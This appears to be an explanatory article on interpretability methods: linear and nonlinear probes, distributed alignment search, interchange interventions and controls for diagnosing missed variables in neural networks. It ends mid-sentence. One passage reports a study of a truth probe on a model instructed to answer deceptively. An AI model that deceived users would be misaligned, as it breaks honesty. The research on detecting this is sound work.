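# How to tell whether a linear search has missed a nonlinearly encoded variable in a neural network

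## What does it mean for a linear search to miss a variable?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, often by looking for variables inside the network. A variable is any quantity that changes with the input and could matter for the answer, such as the tone of a film review, the weekday a question asks about, or whether two symbols match. Most searches use linear tools, which rely on the assumption that the network stores each variable along a direction, or within a flat slice, of the space of its internal states. This assumption has worked often enough that researchers now make it by habit. But linear searches sometimes find nothing when other evidence suggests that the variable is there. From that result alone, a researcher can't tell whether the network stores the variable in some curved or tangled form or whether the search failed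 for a more ordinary reason.

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this as a chain of functions, in which each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes the next list. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation vector. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and it has one such vector for every layer and every position in the text. In BERT-base, an early language model with 12 layers, each vector contains 768 numbers and is therefore a point in a 768-dimensional space. A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin of that space.

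### Reading a variable and changing it

To read a variable, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vectors, labels each one with the variable's value, and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. The probe's score on held-out inputs measures the variable's decodability. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so its boundary between values is flat. A nonlinear probe is more flexible. It is usually a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), but sometimes it is a linear probe that also receives squares and products of the activations. The probe gap is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's score on the same held-out data.

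A high probe score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether later layers use it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature often conflates the two. They distinguish the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation vector) from its use (the step from activation vector to output), and probes test only formation.

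Interchange interventions provide evidence about whether a network uses a variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part or all of the base's activation vector with the corresponding values from the source's, and lets the network finish the computation. The researcher predicts the output from a hypothesis about what the replaced part encodes. A whole-vector patch replaces the entire vector at one layer and position, while a subspace intervention replaces only the coordinates in a chosen linear subspace.

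Whether a test finds a variable can depend on the choice of coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network keeps x₁ as a separate variable. If so, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's x₁ should change the output from "false" to "true". The base's neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's hold (0.60, 1.28). Copying the source's first neuron into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. But rotating both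 vectors back by 20 degrees recovers the original inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate there and rotating the result forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output becomes "true". The first swap missed x₁ because the network stores it along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates this. It rotates both activation vectors, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. With h_b and h_s for the base and source vectors, R for the rotation and Π for the operation that keeps only the chosen coordinates, Lee and colleagues write the new vector as

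h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_b + Π R h_s].

The researcher fixes the number of swapped coordinates in advance. Gradient descent then adjusts R, with the network frozen, to make the outputs after the swap match the hypothesis's predictions as closely as possible. The share of interventions that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives four symbols and judges whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis was that the network computes each pair's equality separately and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at its best setting, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. Guessing would give about 0.50, since the output is yes or no.

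The rotation in DAS is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates before the swap. The map does not have to be linear, but Sutter and colleagues proved that if it is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

### When a search counts as a miss

A linear search has missed a variable when the network's behavior, or a nonlinear probe, indicates that the information is present at some layer, but linear probes or subspace interventions at that layer fail to find it. Diagnosing a miss involves comparing how well the variable can be decoded, how much the network's behavior depends on it, and whether interventions on it succeed. If a network reliably gives the right answers on a task that depends on the variable, and its answers change when only that variable changes in the input, then something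 inside the network must carry the distinction.

A miss in this sense is a set of results, and a nonlinear encoding is one possible explanation for them. An encoding is nonlinear if no linear subspace holds the variable in a way that lets a researcher read and change it separately from other variables. An experiment tests only some subspaces, so a miss alone doesn't prove that the encoding is nonlinear. Researchers can check the method with a positive control, running it on a case where they know the encoding is linear. If the method fails there too, they can't use its results to conclude anything about the original variable.

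### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for searching linearly rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Its popular wording, from a 2022 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that used the phrase, many simply to justify a linear method. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Svete and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that fits subspace interventions better, called the linear subspace hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, some linear subspace contains all the information about a concept, and the directions perpendicular to it contain none.

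The scope of the hypothesis was vague until Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form from a strong one in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the weak form, some or many of the variables a network uses correspond to linear directions, and in the strong form, all or the vast majority do. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, because finding linear variables, however many, doesn't show how the network encodes the rest. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

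The survey by Lee and colleagues supports this split. It includes linear encodings of sentiment, of the latitude and longitude of places, and of the release dates of books, as well as reports of circles, spirals and concentric layers. Lee and colleagues also point out that the weak form cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They would therefore replace the general hypothesis with many small ones, each about one variable, in one model, at one location, on one set of inputs, and each stating whether it concerns formation or use.

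Diagnosis works at that scale, where neither general form helps much. The weak form is compatible with every explanation of a failed search. Assuming the strong form settles the question too early, because if all variables are linear, a competent linear search that finds nothing means the network does not have the variable.

### Four situations that share one name

Papers apply the word "nonlinear" to at least four different findings, and a researcher who mixes them up will run the wrong test next.

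A linear search can miss a variable because no linear probe can read it. Whatever weights the probe uses, vectors with different values of the variable are mixed together on both sides of its threshold. The network may still store such a variable linearly, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows. The paper distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Under linear representation, the activation vector is a sum in which each feature contributes its value times a fixed vector of its own, so that h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m. Linear accessibility also requires that each feature have a probe vector b_i whose weighted sum b_i·h is close to z_i. When the activation vector holds more features than it has coordinates, each probe also picks up traces of the other features, and these traces add up.

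In theory, linear probes need many more coordinates than nonlinear decoders. Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from on the order of k log(m/k) coordinates, by classical results on compressed sensing. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). A network with a number of coordinates between those two could give every feature its own fixed direction, and linear probes could still fail to recover the features. The proof requires a small error for every possible combination of k active features, which is stricter than the average score that researchers usually report, so real probes may do better than the bound suggests.

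A linear probe can read a variable well even when a straight shift fails to change it. A straight shift, also known as steering, adds the same vector to every activation. Sometimes it fails only because the researcher chose the wrong vector. Suppose a network stores p along (1, 0) and q along (1, 1), so that the activation vector is (p + q, q). The probe (1, −1) reads p exactly. Adding (1, 0) raises p by 1 and leaves q alone, but adding the probe's own vector (1, −1) raises p by 2 and lowers q by 1, even though everything in this example is linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that a probe and a displacement are different mathematical objects that happen to have the same number of entries. If an invertible matrix A re-expresses the activations, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw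 (the inverse transpose of A applied to w).

Another failure occurs when the activations lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activation vectors for each answer, fitted a curve through the averages, and moved the model's activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to an adjacent one. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer near the midpoint. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar distortion in a model whose outputs formed a bell curve over numbers.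 Shifting the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward a mean of 700 made the bell curve far too wide by the time its mean reached 500.

Trouble with steering does not predict that a subspace intervention will fail. In the weekday experiment, the straight and curved paths begin and end at the same two vectors, and steering goes wrong only at the points in between. An interchange intervention copies values that a real source input produced, so it need not use any of those intermediate points.

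The weekday circle also illustrates a third use of the word, for a variable that fills several dimensions. Arranging seven days in a ring takes a plane rather than a single direction, but a linear probe can still pick out any one day, because a straight line can separate one point of a circle from the rest. Lee and colleagues list the circle among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), would not rule it out as linear on the number of dimensions alone. Olah argues that the original definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that only the second matters. It requires features to combine by addition and to grow stronger by scaling, and a feature with several dimensions can do both. This convention is more useful for diagnosis, because DAS can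 find a variable that occupies a plane, provided the researcher lets it swap at least two coordinates. If it can swap only one, it will fail because of that setting.

The hardest case for linear tools is a variable that the network stores by magnitude instead of direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of tokens (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). Two variables then share a direction and differ in their magnitude along it. A subspace captures both variables or neither, depending on whether it includes that direction, so adding dimensions does not separate them.

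### A four-value example

One coordinate of the activation vector is enough to show the effect. Suppose this coordinate, z, takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Variable A is the sign of z. Variable B is 1 when z is −1 or 1, and 0 when z is −3 or 3, so it indicates whether the magnitude of z is small or large.

| z | A | B | z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | negative | 0 | 9 |
| −1 | negative | 1 | 1 |
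| 1 | positive | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | positive | 0 | 9 |

A linear probe with a threshold at zero reads A perfectly. For B, the usual measure of how well z ranks the cases is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with B = 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen case with B = 0. Both −1 and 1 lie above −3 and below 3, so z ranks two of the four pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

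A linear probe looks better when judged by accuracy. A probe that answers "B = 1" whenever z exceeds −2 is right about −3, −1 and 1 and wrong only about 3. Its accuracy is 75%, against 50% for always giving the same answer, and a researcher who saw only this figure might report a weak linear encoding of B. No linear probe can do better, because separating the middle values from the outer ones takes two thresholds and a linear probe has only one. Ordinary training may not reach even 75%. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, learns a weight of zero here because the data are symmetric, and assigns all four values a probability of one half. A probe that receives z² instead can read B without error, because a threshold at 5 separates the 1s from the 9s.

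Now we want to change B and leave A as it is. Suppose the base has z = −3, which is negative and large, and the source has z = 1, which is positive and small. The edited state should be negative and small, so z should be −1. Copying z from the source gives 1, which changes B as intended but also flips A. The only smaller subspace of a line is the zero point, and swapping that changes nothing. A fixed shift also fails, because adding 2 takes −3 to −1, as desired, but takes 3 to 5, a value the network never produces.

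The correct edit keeps the base's sign and takes the source's magnitude, z′ = sign(z_base) × |z_source|, which here gives −1. As an alignment map, it splits z into its sign and magnitude, swaps the magnitude, and multiplies the two back together. If the network outputs both A and B, this edit is correct for all 16 combinations of base and source. Copying z is correct only for the 8 combinations in which the base and source already share a sign, for an IIA of 50%. Leaving z unchanged also scores 50%, because it is correct whenever the two magnitudes already agree.

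The score depends on which variables the output shows. If the output showed only B, copying z would succeed in all 16 cases, and a subspace intervention would reach an IIA of 100% on B even though z ranks B no better than chance. Copying z would still damage A, but the output wouldn't show the damage.

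## What else can explain a failed subspace intervention?

A subspace intervention fails when its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is no better than the score from swapping nothing or swapping a random subspace of the same size. A nonlinear encoding can cause this, but so can several more ordinary problems, and the IIA may be similar in every case. Other tests help narrow down the cause. In the table below, "behavior" means whether the output changes when only the variable changes in the input. A patch or an intervention "works" if the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

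| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Behavior | Whole-vector patch | Subspace intervention | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Changes | Works | Works | Linear encoding, though the swap may damage variables that the output doesn't show |
| High | High | Changes | Works | Fails | Poor search, too few dimensions, incomplete edit, wrong algorithm, or a direction shared with another variable |
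| Low | High | Changes | Works | Fails | Nonlinear encoding, wrong labels, wrong algorithm, or poor search |
| Low | Low | Changes | Works | Fails | Wrong algorithm, or probes that are too weak or didn't train properly |
| High | High | Changes | Fails | Fails | An unused copy, with the working information at another position, spread over several, or backed up elsewhere |
| Low | Low | Changes | Fails | Fails | Wrong layer or position, or information spread over several |
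| High or low | High | Doesn't change | No effect | No effect | Decodable but unused |

A nonlinear encoding would most naturally give a low linear score, a high nonlinear score and a successful whole-vector patch, but a high linear score doesn't rule out a nonlinear encoding. In the four-value example, a linear probe reads the sign of z perfectly, yet swapping z changes the magnitude as well as the sign.

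### What behavior and whole-vector patches show

Suppose a language model continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". Only the noun's number differs, so the network must use number somewhere between input and output. But a 12-layer model reading a 20-token sentence has 240 activation vectors, one for each layer and position, and we can't tell from the behavior which of them encode number.

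A whole-vector patch tests one of the 240 vectors by copying it from the plural sentence into the singular one. If the output changes from "is" to "are", the vector must carry grammatical number or something that depends on it, because the patch copies nothing else from the plural sentence.

That "something" may be a later step in the computation, such as the choice of "are" itself. At the last layer and position, the patch works no matter how the network reached its answer, because that one vector determines the next word. So a successful patch shows where the information is, but not that the network stores the variable separately there.

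In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used patches to find such a location in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. It can do this through attention, the step that collects information from earlier positions.

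The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where this made the network predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. They tried five points in the computation and every position within three tokens of the closing bracket. Vectors from before the second layer's attention step restored essentially nothing. The vector just after that step, at the closing bracket's position, restored the right answer every time. Sharma and colleagues note that the architecture guarantees this perfect score, since the rest of the computation depends only on the restored vector. But the point where recovery begins is informative, because it places the retrieval in the second layer's attention.

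### A probe can read a variable that the network doesn't use

The bracket networks also seem to contain decodable variables that they do not use. Sharma and colleagues trained linear probes for two further variables, depth (how many brackets are open) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms). Once the network has found the top of the stack, it does not need either variable to choose the type of a closing bracket. On held-out strings similar to the training data, the probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, so the distance probe was fairly weak.

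They then removed the directions that the probes had found. If P is the projection onto those directions, this changes each vector h to h′ = h − Ph. They compared the resulting change in accuracy with the change from removing random subspaces of the same size from the 64-dimensional vectors.

| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
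| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing a few distance directions barely changed accuracy, while removing random ones lowered it considerably, presumably because random subspaces overlap with directions that carry the bracket type. Removing the depth directions caused no drop in networks trained on harder versions of the task. But blocking the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random attention link.

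A result in the paper's appendix makes the obvious reading, that the networks encode depth and distance but ignore them, less certain. When the researchers removed the directions from the queries and keys, the vectors a transformer compares to determine where attention goes, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.890 with 32. The network apparently uses these directions to direct attention. The failed intervention may have come too late. The probes read the output of the final layer, and by then attention has already retrieved the bracket, so removing the directions there would not disturb the retrieval.

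The other result concerns the top of the stack, which a linear probe reads from the activation vector with 100% accuracy and which the network clearly needs. Removing the direction the probe found had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the activation vector. But their patches show that the vector carries the bracket type to the output, so the removal probably left much of that information in place. If the method barely affects a variable that the network needs, its failure to affect depth and distance is weak evidence that the network ignores them.

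A researcher can test whether a network uses a variable by removing it before the point where the network would read it and comparing the result with the effect of removing random subspaces. The researcher can then repeat the procedure on a variable that the network is known to use.

A subtler version of the problem arises when the network uses the variable but the probe reads it from different features than the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear truth probe on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change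 in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. An intervention built from a probe's weights can therefore fail even when the variable is linearly encoded and the network uses it. DAS is less prone to this failure because it chooses its subspace by the effect on the network's output instead of by a probe.

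### The hypothesized algorithm may be wrong

The argument from behavior holds for variables in the input, such as the number of a noun, but not for intermediate steps, because different algorithms can produce the same answers. Suppose a network receives three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if all three are 1. It first computes "b and c", and its hidden layer holds two numbers, a and "b and c". A researcher wrongly assumes that it first computes "a and b" and then combines the result with c.

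This layer doesn't encode the variable "a and b", so even a perfect nonlinear probe can't always recover it. When the layer holds 1 and 0, the input may have been (1, 1, 0), for which "a and b" is true, or (1, 0, 1), for which it is false. The network's output is still correct for every input, and patching the whole layer always gives the source's answer.

The IIA doesn't make the mistake clear either. If the researcher copies only the first number from the source, the output matches the wrong hypothesis in 56 of the 64 combinations of base and source, or 87.5%. It already matches in 52 when nothing is swapped. The researcher could easily take a score of 87.5% as evidence of an imperfect linear encoding that a nonlinear method might capture better. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) complains more generally that alignment search scores don't show how a hypothesis is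 wrong.

The individual failures are more informative than the average. In this example, all eight occur when the source has a = 1, the base has c = 1, and the two differ in b. Random noise or poor training would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) turns this idea into a method. The method first runs DAS at each candidate layer and position to find the best place for a variable. It then tries the trained swap on every ordered pair from a sample of inputs and records the results as a graph. Finally, it looks for groups of nearly interchangeable inputs, meaning groups with at least 98% of the possible links between their members. A hypothesis that holds within such groups and fails between them is probably right for some inputs and wrong for others. A researcher can also run the same search for a rival algorithm, here "b and c". If the rival scores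 close to 100% at the same layer, a nonlinear encoding isn't needed to explain why the first hypothesis failed.

### The information may be elsewhere or in several places

A search at the wrong layer or position will fail however the network encodes the variable. The right location can differ even between networks with the same architecture and task. In most of the bracket networks that Sharma and colleagues trained, the second layer's attention located the top of the stack. One network that started from different random weights used the first layer's attention instead and reached comparable accuracy. A researcher who assumed that both networks used the same layer would have searched one of them in the wrong place.

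Information can also take more than one route. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks on simple sentences in which the verb had to agree with the subject, with other nouns in between. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information traveled through the first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes.

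Patching the whole vector at each layer and position in turn will find the variable's location if it has a single one. If all of these patches fail, the researcher can patch several positions together. If that works, the information is spread out or duplicated across positions, and a subspace search at one position would have failed even if the variable were perfectly linear.

### Backup pathways can hide an effect

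Duplication raises a familiar problem in the philosophy of causation. Interventions rest on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Mueller illustrates the weakness of this idea with a standard example of overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break without Suzy's rock, and likewise without Billy's, so neither counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

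Two neurons might each be enough to push a later neuron close to its maximum. When both are active, changing either one has little effect, so testing one component at a time misses both. Mueller recommends testing sets of components and intervening in both directions, removing a signal where it is present and inserting it where it is absent. Insertion helps because either component alone may be enough to produce the behavior when neither was active before.

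It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, and each component has a measurable effect.

Preemption has better support. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another partly made up for the loss by increasing its own effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing it lowers the final score by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3.

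A recent explanation makes this compensation look less like an emergency response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, as in an ordinary interchange intervention). The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

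E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. If γ_r is negative, the component acts as a counterweight. It offsets part of the core's signal even in the intact model, and when the signal weakens, so does the opposition. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The ratio of counterweights to reinforcing components may not be typical, since the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false.

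An intervention can have a large effect without changing the model's answer. In Gemma, swapping the core neurons to their opposite values reduced the margin in favor of the correct answers from 9.50 to 4.38, summed over true and false statements, but the model still favored its original answer on average. IIA counts only changed answers, so it could record most of these swaps as failures. Reporting the change in margin alongside IIA would reveal the effect, and swapping at several strengths would show whether other components are damping it.

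### The search itself may have failed

Gradient descent can leave DAS with a poor rotation. The search may also have too little data or too few coordinates to swap. Rerunning it from different random starts and checking that the training loss falls will catch the worst cases. A stronger test is to plant a signal in the activations and see whether the method finds it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used such tests on chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a language model writes while working toward an answer. They examined whether a model has already decided on an answer when a probe can read that answer from its activations. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, worked through puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases, but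 identified the eventual answer in only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

The probe could have scored low on the eventual answer because it was too insensitive, so the researchers added a signal for the correct answer to the activations and trained the probe again. It scored 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, so it could detect even a faint signal of this type. On a second set of puzzles it missed the signal at a tenth of full strength (17.7% against 17.3% by chance), so its failure to find the answer there is weaker evidence. Even a probe that detects the planted signal may miss the model's own answer, because the researchers chose the signal's direction and the model may encode its answer differently.

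Some of their other probes, trained on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, never learned. The training loss of the probes for the next-named candidate ended between 1.80 and 1.91, while uniform guessing gave about 1.79 on the same type of puzzle. Han and colleagues declined to compute accuracies for this experiment, and they stress that a probe that doesn't train provides no evidence that the information is absent. A DAS run whose loss doesn't fall provides no such evidence either.

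Their intervention had a similar problem. They tried to change which candidate Qwen3.5-4B would name next by shifting its activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. Before interpreting the results, they checked whether the method worked by applying the same shift at the point where the model writes its final answer. The shift should have changed some of the 400 answers there, but it changed none. It did alter the next token in 20 of 400 cases at the original positions. Still, under a rule the researchers had set in advance, the failed check made the intervention's result uninterpretable.

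They then replaced the entire activation vector at layer 20 with one from just before the model named a different candidate. The model named that candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Almost nothing changed when they used a vector from before another mention of the same candidate, or when they added random noise of matching size.

These results resemble a nonlinear encoding because a probe can read the variable and a whole-vector patch changes it, but a targeted edit doesn't. Han and colleagues list a nonlinear code as one possible explanation, alongside a shift that takes the activations outside their normal range and a probe that captures only part of what the network uses. Because the targeted method also failed in a case where it should have worked, we can't use the results to favor one of these explanations over the others.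 The success of the whole-vector patch is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Han and colleagues note, the vector just before a word must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word.

### The edit may be incomplete or damage other variables

Even when a search finds roughly the right subspace, the swap may leave part of the old value behind, or it may change something else the network needs. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of the open language model Pythia. They used sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". A good edit would change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the nearer noun ("keys"). After each edit, they used separate validation probes to read both variables from the new activation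 vector. These probes were trained on different data from the probes used to make the edits.

Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target. It is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's output and the desired output. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 0.7, completeness is 0.7. Selectivity measures how little the edit moves the probe's output for the other variable, with 1 meaning no change. The two tend to trade off, since stronger edits are usually more complete and less selective. Canby and colleagues therefore combine them into a single reliability score, the harmonic mean

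R = 2CS / (C + S),

where C is completeness and S is selectivity. It is high only if both are high. An edit with a completeness of 0.30 and a selectivity of 0.95 has a reliability of only about 0.46.

The researchers compared three linear methods with three nonlinear ones. INLP and RLACE remove the target by deleting directions from which a linear probe can decode it, while AlterRep moves the vector across the linear probes' boundaries. The nonlinear methods train an MLP probe and change the vector in whatever way makes that probe output the desired value. The table gives reliability in each model's final layer, with each method at its best setting.

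| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (linear) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep (linear) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Best nonlinear method | 0.552 | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.951 |

The nonlinear methods were also more reliable in the earlier layers of every model. AlterRep did better only in BERT's last three layers. MLP validation probes might have favored the nonlinear edits, so Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison in BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same. The more complete an edit was, the more it tended to lower the model's accuracy at choosing the verb, so the edits affected the models' behavior as well as the probes.

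Canby and colleagues suggest that some models may encode the subject's grammatical number nonlinearly, particularly in their middle layers. The final-layer results are a reason to be cautious about this interpretation. As they point out, information that determines the output has to be linearly separable by the final layer, so nonlinear encoding is a poor explanation for the large advantage that nonlinear methods still had there in most models, especially GPT-2. These methods may instead do better because they fit the change to each activation vector individually, while INLP and RLACE apply the same projection to all of them.

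The same framework applies to subspace interventions. After a swap, the researcher can run independent probes for the target and for other variables on the new vector. If the target's probe still decodes the base's value, the swap was incomplete. If the target has changed but other variables have changed too, that damage may be causing the network's wrong answers. Tiwari and colleagues also check for general breakdown by counting how many outputs are still valid answers. In their experiments all of them were, so the flipped answers didn't come from a model that had stopped working. Switching to a more precise linear method may also help, because if the failure then disappears, the encoding was not the cause. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that these two alternative methods delete a variable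 in a more targeted way.

### How positive controls change the odds

How much a failure says about the encoding depends on how often the search fails on linear variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search misses 95% of nonlinearly encoded variables and 30% of linearly encoded ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the failure = odds before × (miss rate if nonlinear ÷ miss rate if linear).

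If a search fails on 95% of nonlinearly encoded variables and 30% of linearly encoded ones, a failure multiplies the odds of a nonlinear encoding by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3. A researcher who gave the nonlinear explanation a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) before the search should give it about 44% afterward. But if positive controls show that the search misses only 5% of linear variables, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and the same failure raises the chance from 20% to about 83%.

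A few controls can't establish a miss rate as low as 5%. If a search finds all of 20 variables known to be linear, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and at that rate the multiplier is only about 7. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% takes 59 successes with no misses. The controls also need to resemble the case in question. Finding a strong two-valued variable with plenty of data is weak evidence that a search would find a faint one with 30 values at another layer. Csordás and colleagues had closely matched controls for their small recurrent networks, because linear interventions succeeded on larger networks trained for the same task.

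Positive controls also can't rule out causes unrelated to the quality of the search. Even a perfect search will fail if the network doesn't use the variable or follows a different algorithm. Suppose the researcher starts with a 20% chance that the encoding is nonlinear, 60% that it is linear, and 20% that the network doesn't use the variable. If the more reliable search, which misses 5% of linear variables, fails, those chances become 45%, 7%, and 48%. The researcher would then learn more from testing whether the network uses the variable than from improving the search. If that test shows that it does, the chance of a nonlinear encoding rises to 86%.

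## When does a gap between linear and nonlinear probes show nonlinear encoding?

If a nonlinear probe scores much higher than a linear probe on the same activation vectors, the vectors contain information about the variable that the linear probe can't extract. This gap doesn't by itself show that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly, because the nonlinear probe may have computed the variable from other information in the vectors.

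Suppose a layer stores two numbers, a and b, in separate coordinates. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly (75%), while an MLP probe can classify all four. The gap is 25 points, even though the layer encodes a and b linearly and the network may never compare them. A well-known probe gap in a network trained on the board game Othello had a similar origin.

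Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. If every sentence produces a different activation vector, such a probe could recover anything the sentence determines, including variables the network doesn't use. A gap between linear and nonlinear probes would then be normal for any variable that takes some work to compute.

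### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to sort each word of a sentence into one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

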